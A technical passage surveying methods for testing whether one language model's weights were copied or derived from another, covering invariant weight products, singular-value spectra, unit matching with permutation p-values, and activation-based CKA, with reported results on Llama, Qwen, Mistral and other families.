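A reordering Π changes E to EΠ, Q to QΠ and K to KΠ. Since ΠΠᵀ is the identity, every Π in the expression cancels. The result is a table with one row and one column per token. Each entry is roughly the attention score that the layer would give a pair of tokens if it read their embeddings directly. Reordering the stream doesn't change which token each row and column represents, so the examiner knows which entries of two such tables to compare. HuRef builds similar tables from OV and from the product of the feed-forward matrices, then computes the cosine between the two models' tables.

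Tang and colleagues implemented this with 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers of each model. They repeated every shuffle with three random seeds. The full shuffle reduced the direct cosine to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but HuRef's score was still 1.0000 for both. It was also 1.0000 after each kind of shuffle on its own. This confirms the algebra, but the test of recognition was easy because the weights were otherwise unchanged.

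HuRef's main comparison was harder because it included fine-tuned, merged and quantized models from seven families. The score averaged 0.933 over 98 related pairs and 0.003 over 672 unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.5 matched no unrelated pairs and missed six related ones. HuRef's main weakness is with models that have had long further training.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) show in *SELF* that a dishonest accuser can search for tokens that make two unrelated models look similar. A public rule for choosing tokens, fixed before anyone names a suspect, would remove most of the accuser's freedom to do this.

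### Comparing singular values and eigenvalues

Another way to handle a reordered or rotated residual stream is to reduce QᵀK to its singular values, which requires no tokens. Reordering or rotating the stream turns QᵀK into ΠᵀQᵀKΠ, which has different entries but stretches vectors by the same factors, so its singular values don't change. In the example, swapping the two stream coordinates changes the product's rows to (1, 3) and (0, 1), but the singular values remain 3.30 and 0.30.

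The singular values of Q alone would not have been enough to recognise the model, because the developer doubled them. Thakur and Khoury showed this failure on small networks by rescaling hidden units. Comparing the singular values of individual matrices then gave an AUC of 0.0, meaning every derived model looked less similar to its parent than every independent model did.

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compares two models using the singular values of QᵀK and OV. For each layer, it keeps the larger singular values, since fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. It then rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between the models. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm pairs the layers in order, with a penalty for each one it skips. A second version reduces each layer to the average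 of its rescaled singular values and compares how that average changes with depth.

The GhostSpec paper tested its method on 55 pairs of models, mostly involving Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. The related models included fine-tunes, pruned and merged models, and enlarged ones such as the 11-billion-weight Chunky-Lemon-Cookie. GhostSpec scored 0.976 for copies of Llama-2-7B with rescaled or reordered weights, which is effectively its maximum in this test. The direct cosine gave 0.60 and 0.39 for the same copies.

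Across all 55 pairs, the main version reached an F1 score of 0.987, which corresponds to one mistake. F1 combines the share of derived models that a method detects with the share of the models it flags that really are derived. The second version scored 0.973, with two mistakes, and the direct cosine scored 0.901, with seven. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise F1 on these same pairs, so all three scores are biased upward.

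The threshold matters because independently trained models can also score fairly high. In a separate comparison of eight larger models, GhostSpec gave Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B a similarity of 0.78, although the two companies trained them independently. Huawei's disputed Pangu Pro MoE scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B, higher than the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14B and its own coding version. The Pangu score agrees with the earlier evidence from standard deviations, but Pangu and the coding version scored only 0.77, just below the unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues call the Pangu result a potential connection that needs further evidence.

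SELF adds eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it doesn't turn. Zhang and colleagues compute the singular values of QᵀK and the eigenvalues of QKᵀ. The rewrite with A changes the second product to AQKᵀA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The nonzero eigenvalues of QKᵀ are also those of QᵀK (a standard result in linear algebra), so SELF in effect describes QᵀK by both its singular values and its eigenvalues.

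Training can move a matrix's eigenvalues much further than its singular values. If training adds a change Δ to a matrix, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of Δ. Eigenvalues have no such limit. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1) are 1. Changing the zero to 0.01 moves them to about 1.17 and 0.83, a shift 17 times as large as the change, while neither singular value moves by more than 0.01. Real weight matrices may be less sensitive than this.

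SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, scales each list to length one, and adds up the absolute differences between two models. A model's record is only 4,096 numbers. Related models should have a small distance, and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | 0.63 |
| Llama2-7B and Code Llama | 12.7 |
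| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B and a version pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 23.3 |
| Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B (unrelated) | 34.5 |

The distance between any two of ten unrelated models was above 40. The threshold therefore separates related from unrelated models in every pair tested, though the pruned model's distance was close to it. Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were at distances of 3.4 to 4.8 from their Qwen or Llama bases. Despite their name, these models are derived from Qwen and Llama, because DeepSeek made them by training the existing weights on its larger model's answers.

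To test rewrites, Zhang and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model that doesn't use RoPE, so any invertible A is possible. They drew a random A for each head in the first eight layers. The absolute changes to the query weights added up to 4.8 million, but the model's raw output scores shifted by less than 0.0003 and the SELF distance was 0.026. Reordering the residual stream gave a distance of 0.005. Both distances would be zero without rounding errors.

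The formulas in GhostSpec and SELF omit the normalisation gains. If a developer multiplies one gain by ten and divides the matching columns of Q, K and V by ten, the model behaves as before but the singular values of QᵀK and OV change. Multiplying the gains into Q, K and V before computing the products would prevent this.

### Removing what all trained models share

A feed-forward block's first matrix, W_in, maps the residual stream to the hidden units, and its last, W_out, maps them back, so their product M = W_out·W_in maps the stream to itself. Reordering the hidden units leaves M unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A gated block has two input matrices, the gate G and the up-projection U, and one output matrix, the down-projection D. A developer can rescale U and D without changing G, so this rescaling leaves DU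 unchanged but changes DG.

Comparing M directly would overstate the similarity of unrelated models, because training gives M an unusually strong component along the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury found this in six families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. The cause appears to be the residual connection, where a block adds its output to its input. A 24-layer network with these connections developed the pattern fully, while one without them stayed at chance level. Thakur and Khoury suggest that training makes small, coordinated changes to a block's two matrices that accumulate along the diagonal, but they call this explanation plausible but unproven.

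Since independent models share this component, Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

M − (tr(M)/d)·I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the stream and I is the identity matrix. For example, let one model's M have rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and let an independent model's have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0.25, entirely because of the diagonals. Subtracting the identity leaves (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), (0, 0), whose cosine is zero. On small GPT-2 models, this step cut the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

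The remainder, scaled to length one, is called a centered residual signature. The comparison between two models pairs the layers with the most similar signatures and averages the cosines. Both models need the same number of layers and the same stream width.

Thakur and Khoury built two benchmarks for which they knew every model's history. One has 52 pairs of small feed-forward networks, and the other has 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The derived models were fine-tuned, pruned or quantized, and the non-derived models included students distilled from random starting weights. The signature separated derived from non-derived models perfectly on both benchmarks. In the GPT-2 test, the lowest score for a derived model was 0.855, for one with 70% of its weights pruned. The highest score for any other model was 0.004, and distilled students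 averaged 0.002 even though they had learned to imitate their teachers.

Among public models of Llama 2-7B's size, the scores of derived and independent models were similarly far apart. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. None of the seven independent models with similar designs scored above 0.0004. Heavy training removed much of the signal from Code Llama, but it still scored hundreds of times higher than the closest independent model.

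Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward units of four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The signature's score changed by less than 0.0000001, while the direct cosine similarity fell by more than 93%. In the small feed-forward networks, the signature also kept an AUC of 1.0 after reordering, strong rescaling and brief fine-tuning combined. Matching the hidden units first worked equally well, but took 388 milliseconds per pair on the GPT-2 models, compared with 5 milliseconds for the signature.

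These tests did not include reordering the residual stream. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the stream would destroy the signature, but dismiss this as a threat because of the learned gains. Reordering is a special case of rotation that those gains do allow, as Zeng and colleagues prove and Tang and colleagues demonstrate on working models. It changes M to ΠᵀMΠ, which moves the entries to new positions, so an examiner using the signature has to restore the order of the stream first.

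The table shows how the quantities respond to each rewrite, assuming the examiner has already multiplied the gains into the matrices:

| Quantity | Reordered hidden units | Paired maps on Q and K | Reordered stream | Rotated stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight cosine | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| HuRef's products | same | same | same | same |
| Singular values of QᵀK | same | same | same | same |
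| Centered residual signature | same | same | changes | changes |

### What a spectrum leaves out

Singular values stay the same under every rewrite in the table because they leave out so much information about the matrix. In Llama 2-7B, QᵀK has 16.8 million entries but at most 4,096 singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors, but not in which directions. The matrix with rows (3.30, 0) and (0, 0.30) has the same singular values as the product in the example, yet it acts on vectors differently. Unrelated models can therefore look alike more easily, as Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B did.

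It also makes close relatives hard to tell apart. SELF reports the same distance from the base model, 0.6330, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for an "abliterated" Qwen2.5-7B, which someone had edited so that it no longer refuses requests. This would be expected if the edit did not change the query and key matrices. The similarity might not matter to a licence holder, but the two models respond very differently to requests for help with a crime.

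*Who Built This Model?* (August 2026) compares singular values with directions to measure how much detail is missing. To calculate its spectral score, it takes the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared singular values, correlates the resulting layer-by-layer curves for two models, and averages over seven types of matrix. The sum of squared singular values equals the sum of squared entries, so for weights that average close to zero, the curve has almost the same shape as the standard deviation curve of Yoon and colleagues. The score mainly extends their method to feed-forward matrices.

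To compare directions, the paper takes the singular vectors for each matrix's 256 largest singular values. It measures the angles between the subspaces these vectors span in the two models. A cosine of 1 means the models share a direction, and 0 means a direction in one is at right angles to all 256 in the other. The final score, called subspace alignment, averages only the three worst-aligned directions in each of the three worst layers, then averages over the types of matrix.

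| Model compared with its base | Spectral score | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca data | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all of the Alpaca data | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.998 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.998 | 0.208 |

The spectral score is nearly the same for all five models, while alignment falls steadily as the amount of Alpaca data grows and is lower still for the official versions. Alignment can also reflect the training method. In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one reinforcement learning method mostly changed the query matrices, while another method changed the feed-forward matrices more.

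A low alignment score is not evidence against descent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct comes from Qwen3-4B but scores only 0.208, because the measure picks out the directions that changed most. The paper applies the measure only to models known to share a base, so it doesn't show what an unrelated pair would score.

The spectral score can also mislead an examiner because, as its designers intended, it rates models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, higher than models from different companies. If Alibaba trained both from random weights, they are independent, and a high score would count towards a false accusation of copying. The paper criticises AWM for scoring such pairs as low as unrelated ones, but a low score is correct when the question is whether someone copied weights.

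Subspace alignment also lacks the advantage of singular values, which stay the same when a matrix's rows are shuffled. Shuffling the rows of a query matrix reorders the entries of its singular vectors and ruins the comparison. HuRef avoids this problem by describing directions in terms of tokens, whose identities don't change when weights are shuffled, but other measures that use directions require the examiner to match up the coordinates first.

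## Matching up the parts of two models and computing a p-value

An examiner can also deal with a rearranged copy by matching the coordinates, hidden units or layers of the suspect model to those of the known model, undoing the rearrangement and then comparing the weights.

Matching the units of two models is an example of what mathematicians call the assignment problem. The examiner scores every possible pair, then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Taking the best pair first doesn't always find it. Suppose unit A in one model scores 0.9 with unit 1 in the other and 0.8 with unit 2, while unit B scores 0.8 with unit 1 and 0.1 with unit 2. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.0, but pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.6.

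The number of ways to pair the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2-7B's residual stream with those of another model has about 13,000 digits. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of units, so matching a layer's 11,008 hidden units takes about 19 times as long as matching the 4,096 coordinates.

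### How AWM lines up two models

Shuffling the residual stream's coordinates reorders the columns of the embedding table, but each row still belongs to the same token. Zeng and colleagues use this in AWM to recover the original order. AWM keeps only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, so each column lists one coordinate's values for the same tokens in both models. It then computes the cosine similarity between every column of the known model's table and every column of the suspect's.

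In this example, someone has moved a model's three coordinates and flipped the sign of one:

| Token | Known 1 | Known 2 | Known 3 | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The cosines between the columns are:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
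| Known 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Known 3 | −1.00 | 0.18 | −0.13 |

The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total of the absolute values, so it pairs known coordinates 1, 2 and 3 with suspect coordinates 2, 3 and 1. The cosine of −1.00 means that the third coordinate also changed sign. In a real copy, further training lowers the cosines of the true pairs, but the columns are much longer, which keeps the cosines of unrelated columns closer to zero. Zeng and colleagues found that about 100 shared tokens are enough for AWM to work. At that length, the cosines of unrelated columns have a spread of about 0.1 around zero.

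Every layer reads from the same residual stream, so this one matching works for the whole model. AWM applies it to the columns of the known model's query and key matrices. If pruning has narrowed the stream, each coordinate of the smaller model is matched to one in the larger model, and the larger model's leftover coordinates are discarded.

Someone may also have rotated the rows of Q and K, as rotary encoding allows. AWM doesn't try to find that rotation. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations. For a query matrix, CKA starts from QᵀQ, the table of dot products between Q's columns. A rotation R cancels out of this table, because

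(RQ)ᵀ(RQ) = QᵀRᵀRQ = QᵀQ

CKA then subtracts the row and column averages from each model's table and takes the cosine between the two results, which also removes any overall scaling. Tang and colleagues showed that ordinary CKA can give unrelated data a score close to 1, so AWM uses an unbiased version.

The final score is the average of the absolute values for Q and K over all layers. The fine-tune Vicuna-7B scores 99.95% against Llama 2-7B, while the independently trained Mistral-7B scores 0.63%. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

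Solving for the rotation would be riskier than ignoring it. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by searching for the one that best maps one model's weights onto the other's, but found that the search also aligned independent models. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million adjustable numbers, so it can fit patterns that arose by chance.

If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM scores every layer of one against every layer of the other and solves a second assignment problem on the table of scores. This works well for deleted layers but less well for repeated ones, because each layer can be matched only once. In SOLAR-10.7B, for example, 16 of the 48 layers would stay unmatched.

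AWM can still fail on two rewrites of a model's weights that its theory doesn't cover. One is rotating the whole residual stream, which turns each embedding column into a mixture of the original columns, so the columns can't be matched one to one. The other is rescaling paired query and key coordinates, which changes QᵀQ by more than an overall scale factor.

### Reordered copies as a comparison group

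Like the direct cosine, AWM's score needs a threshold derived from unrelated models, and having only a few of them limits how strong the evidence can be. The usual measure of strength is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the models were independent. Thakur and Khoury point out that if a suspect scores higher than all of n independent models, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(n + 1). They compared Llama 2-7B with seven independent models of similar design, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/8, or 0.125. Adding fine-tunes of those seven wouldn't lower that limit, because models with a common ancestor don't count as separate samples.

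Training more 7-billion-weight models to enlarge the comparison group would be extremely expensive, so Zhu and colleagues make the comparison models from the known model itself.

Their argument starts with the random values that a developer assigns to the weights before training. The usual methods draw every hidden unit's weights from the same distribution, so all orderings of the units are equally likely. Standard training algorithms such as Adam update each unit by the same rule regardless of its position, so shuffling the units and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling. The trained model was therefore equally likely to have its units in any order.

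If the suspect model is independent of the known one, its weights contain no information about the order of the known model's units, so the real known model should resemble it no more than the shuffled copies do. In that case, if the examiner ranks the real model and its copies by similarity to the suspect, the real one is equally likely to land in any position. If the suspect started from the known model's weights, its units are still in the known model's order, and the real model should rank first.

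For example, the examiner makes 99 shuffled copies and computes their direct cosines with the suspect. The real model scores 0.53 and every copy scores below 0.05. The real model ranks first out of 100, which would happen by luck once in 100 times, so the p-value is 0.01. If three copies had beaten it, the p-value would be 0.04. In general,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (number of copies + 1)

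The direct cosine between Llama 2-7B and the original LLaMA-7B was far higher than chance should allow, although the two models are independent. This approach solves that problem because shuffled copies of Llama 2 keep its gains and uneven weight sizes, so whatever raises the real model's score also raises theirs. Zhu and colleagues ranked the copies by their distance from the suspect's weights and got a p-value of 0.98 for this pair. Other researchers had dismissed the distance between weights as unreliable because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Ranking against shuffled copies seems to make the distances comparable across pairs of models.

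The p-value is exact if the known model's training did not depend on the order of its units. Setting each unit's learning rate by its position would violate this condition. The simplest version of the proof does not hold for dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, but Zhu and colleagues prove a second version that does. Few language model developers still use dropout.

The guarantee holds for any suspect model, so a company that knows how it trained its own model can rely on a low p-value even if it doesn't trust the suspect's publisher. A high p-value is less informative, because someone who steals a model can produce one just by shuffling its units.

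### Getting below 0.01

With 99 reorderings, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, however similar the models are. In the example, a cosine of 0.06 would have given the same p-value as 0.53. A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for a search through millions of models. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 reorderings, each of which requires comparing billions of weights.

Zhu and colleagues remove this limit by matching hidden units. They take the up matrix U from the same layer of both models, compute the cosine between every row of one and every row of the other, and solve the assignment problem to pair the rows. If the suspect is an unshuffled copy, each unit should match the unit with the same number. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so the examiner knows the probabilities in advance and doesn't need to simulate them.

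Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching is to the original order. If unit i of the known model matches unit π(i) of the suspect, and there are h units,

r = 1 − 6 · Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If units 1 to 5 in one model match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the other, the squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five units, only five score 0.9 or higher (the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbours), which gives a p-value of 5/120, or 0.042.

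There are too many possible orderings of 11,008 units to list, but a standard formula based on the t-distribution closely approximates the p-value. With so many units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence. A correlation of 0.1 would be about ten standard deviations above zero, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

A variant of the test matches units by their activations on a set of inputs instead of by their weights. The inputs can be anything, and Zhu and colleagues used random sequences of tokens.

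### Combining the layers

Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them into one. For L layers, it computes

−2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, which is what this sum follows when the models are independent. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017. If all 32 layers of a model had a p-value of 0.05, the combined value would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Unremarkable results don't build up in this way, and 32 layers at 0.5 combine to about 0.97.

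Fisher's method is valid only if the layers' p-values are independent under the null hypothesis. The p-values from feed-forward blocks meet this condition because shuffling the hidden units of one block doesn't change any other block. P-values from matrices that share the residual stream's coordinates aren't independent, so the examiner has to report them separately.

### What the exact tests found

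Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which descend from six separately trained base models. That makes 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. All three tests identified every related pair. These are some of the p-values for comparisons with Llama 2-7B:

| Model | Related to Llama 2-7B? | Weight distance, 99 reorderings | Matching by up matrices | Matching by activations |
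|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama-7B | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The lowest p-values are about the smallest that an ordinary 64-bit number can hold at full precision. For independent pairs, they spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. An examiner could therefore set the threshold at 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 0.01 and still catch all 69 related pairs with either matching test. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's or the original LLaMA's did.

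The up-matrix test also works on larger models. Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ against Llama 2-70B. Two other models of the same shape, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Meta released Llama 2 about six months before Miqu leaked, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later acknowledged that the company had retrained Llama 2.

Two models can be independent even if they share an architecture and training data. To test such a case, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The three exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, with no sign that the models grew more alike. Full training runs for models of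 this size often exceed a trillion tokens, so the experiment covers only the beginning of a typical run.

These tests need the suspect's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead obtains exact p-values from the suspect's outputs and the order of the known model's training data.

### When someone has shuffled the copy

Suppose a developer copies a model and stores hidden units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. Matching the units recovers the new order, but its rank correlation with the original order is zero, so the exact test does not give a small p-value.

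The robust version of the test works because a developer who reorders hidden units has to move the rows of the gate matrix G and the up matrix U together. Zhu and colleagues match the units once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then compute the rank correlation between the two matchings. For the shuffled copy, both matchings are 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation is 1. For an independent model, the matchings might be 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2, 4, 3, 1, which have a correlation of −0.2.

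Using activations also protects the test against rotations of the residual stream, because the hidden units still compute the same values. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama 2-7B's stream and adjusted its normalisation gains to match, without changing its outputs. HuRef's three products, which leave out the gains, gave similarities of 0.08 to 0.10 between the rotated model and the original, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the independent LLaMA-7B. The exact tests also missed the copy, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, but the robust score was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The robust score also stayed extremely low after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual feed-forward blocks from scratch.

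This test loses the exact guarantee because shuffling the known model's units changes both matchings in the same way and leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so the shuffled copies no longer provide a comparison group. No theorem rules out some agreement between the two matchings even when the models are independent, which could happen, for instance, if training tends to produce the same few types of hidden unit everywhere.

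In practice, the robust score behaved much like a p-value. It was close to uniform across the 141 independent pairs and below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related ones. For the two OLMo models, it was 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at the four checkpoints. Among the 16 results from all four tests, at least one as low as 0.03 would turn up by chance about a third of the time.

The 141 pairs provide less evidence than 141 independent pairs would, because six base models can form only 15 independent combinations and the remaining pairs repeat these with fine-tunes. The data are enough to show that scores near 0.5 are normal for unrelated models, but not that a score of 10⁻¹⁰ would occur only once in ten billion comparisons.

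Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate matrix, so Zhu and colleagues train a gated block to imitate each model's original feed-forward block, then compare the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor, GPT, scored 0.36.

### A p-value for the alignment itself

A p-value can also be based on how closely the best alignment of two embedding tables resembles a simple reordering. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) takes the tokens that both models share and computes the rotation matrix that best maps one table onto the other. Even unrelated models have a best rotation, but for a copy with shuffled coordinates, the matrix should have one large entry in each row and column. The Hungarian algorithm selects one entry per row and column to maximize their sum,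 c. A perfect match gives c = n, where n is the number of coordinates.

For independent models, Zhang and Goldstein treat the rotation as completely random and estimate

p ≤ n! · e^(−c²/2)

The exponential approximates the chance of reaching c with one particular reordering, and the factor n! corrects for picking the best of all n! reorderings. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 coordinates, and 896! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so c has to exceed 102 before the p-value drops below 1.

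They tried this on a difficult case. They deleted Qwen2.5-0.5B's embedding table, switched the model to a different tokenizer, set the new embeddings to zero and resumed training:

| Tokens of further training | c (maximum 896) | Coordinates matched correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 | not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ |
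| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ |

The new embedding table contained none of the old values, but its coordinates ended up in the same order as before. This is probably because the other layers still read and wrote the residual stream in that order, so the new embeddings had to fit them.

Zhang and Goldstein call their p-values rigorous, but their proof that the rotation is completely random assumes that one of the embedding tables consists of independent, normally distributed numbers, which is no longer true after training. When nobody has shuffled the copy, the argument from reordered copies gives a safer figure. If every matching is equally likely, the chance that all 896 coordinates match their original positions is 1/896!, or about 10⁻²²⁵⁸. This is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ but just as decisive, and it requires only that training did not depend on the order of the coordinates.

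In a related experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) on two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when their training data differed, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when their data was the same. Programmers often leave the seed at a default value, so two teams using the same code, model shape and seed could start from identical weights. The test would then link their models although neither team had copied the other. An examiner should rule this out before making an accusation.

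### Finding which layers someone copied

The robust test can compare any block of one model with any block of another, even if the blocks have different widths. Meta has said that it made the two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, but the weights also show which layers it kept. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of the large model with all 28 blocks of Llama 3.2-3B and counted a score below 10⁻⁴ as a match. If the scores behave like p-values, only about 0.1 of those 896 comparisons should match by accident. They applied the same method, with thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹⁰, to other pruned models:

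| Pruned model | Layers | Original | Original layers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28 | Llama 3.1-8B | all except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | Llama 3.1-8B | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | 16 | Llama 3.1-8B | 1–15, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 32 | Llama 2-7B | all 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 24 | Llama 2-7B | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |

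For Llama 3.2-3B, Meta evidently removed every sixth layer from the eleventh onwards. Three layers of Llama 3.2-1B have no match, but the regular spacing suggests that they came from layers 24, 27 and 30. One layer of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B also has no match. The test can therefore fail to match individual layers in heavily pruned models, even when it leaves no doubt about the model as a whole.

The matching also shows which hidden units Meta kept. Each block of Llama 3.2-3B has 8,192 hidden units, compared with 14,336 in the original. In the first block, the matches are spread across all 14,336 of the original's units, so Meta didn't just keep the first 8,192.

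Zhang and Goldstein traced SOLAR-10.7B's layers back to Mistral 7B by comparing value matrices, and their result agrees with the developers' own description.

A developer can also copy only part of a layer. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model with some parts taken from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues tested the matrices of its first block one at a time. The p-values were about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrix and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrix, but 0.52 for the gate matrix and 0.72 for the up matrix. An examiner who tested only the gate and up matrices would have missed the connection to Mistral 7B.

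## Comparing what happens inside the models when they run

To compare weights, the examiner has to match the matrices in one model to those in the other, and often their rows too. An examiner who can run both models can skip most of this matching by giving them the same probe set, such as 200 sentences, and comparing their activations. Both models can process the same sentences even if they differ in width, depth or the order of their units.

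### Turning activations into a score

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 2-7B's activations. These classifiers were about 80% accurate on the activations of models fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B, but close to 50%, no better than guessing, on those of unrelated models. Activations therefore contain evidence of descent. But such a classifier expects 4,096 numbers in a fixed order, so it can't process activations from a narrower pruned model, and reordering the residual stream's coordinates would make it fail.

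The paper's final method, also called REEF, needs no training. It feeds both models 200 statements from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each statement, it records the residual stream at layer 18 for the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. This gives each model a table with one row per statement and one column per coordinate of its residual stream.

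REEF compares the two tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which AWM applies to weight matrices. Call the tables X and Y. The first step is to compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between the activations for every pair of probes. K shows which probes the first model represents in similar ways, and L shows the same for the second. Both have 200 rows and 200 columns, however wide the models are. The score is

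CKA(X, Y) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal and H = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ subtracts averages, for n probes and a column of ones written as 1. This is the cosine between K and L after removing their row and column averages.

Suppose three probes produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in the known model, and 1, −1 and 0 in a suspect model whose stream has only one coordinate:

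| | Row of K | Row of L |
|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Probe 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Probe 3 | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |

The averages are already zero. The products of matching entries add up to 2, and the lengths of K and L are √10 and 2, so the CKA is 2/(2√10), or 0.32.

Function-preserving rewrites barely change REEF's score. Rewrites inside a block don't affect the residual stream, and a rotation or reordering of the stream itself cancels out of K, just as a rotation of Q cancels out of QᵀQ in AWM. The full shuffle that reduced the direct cosine below 0.1 in Tang and colleagues' tests left REEF's score at 0.9998. The small drop from 1 is probably due to 16-bit rounding.

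REEF's usual preprocessing weakens this protection. According to *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026), it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the probes. This presumably stops a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the score. Reordering the coordinates still has no effect, but a general rotation changes how widely each coordinate varies, so it can now change the score.

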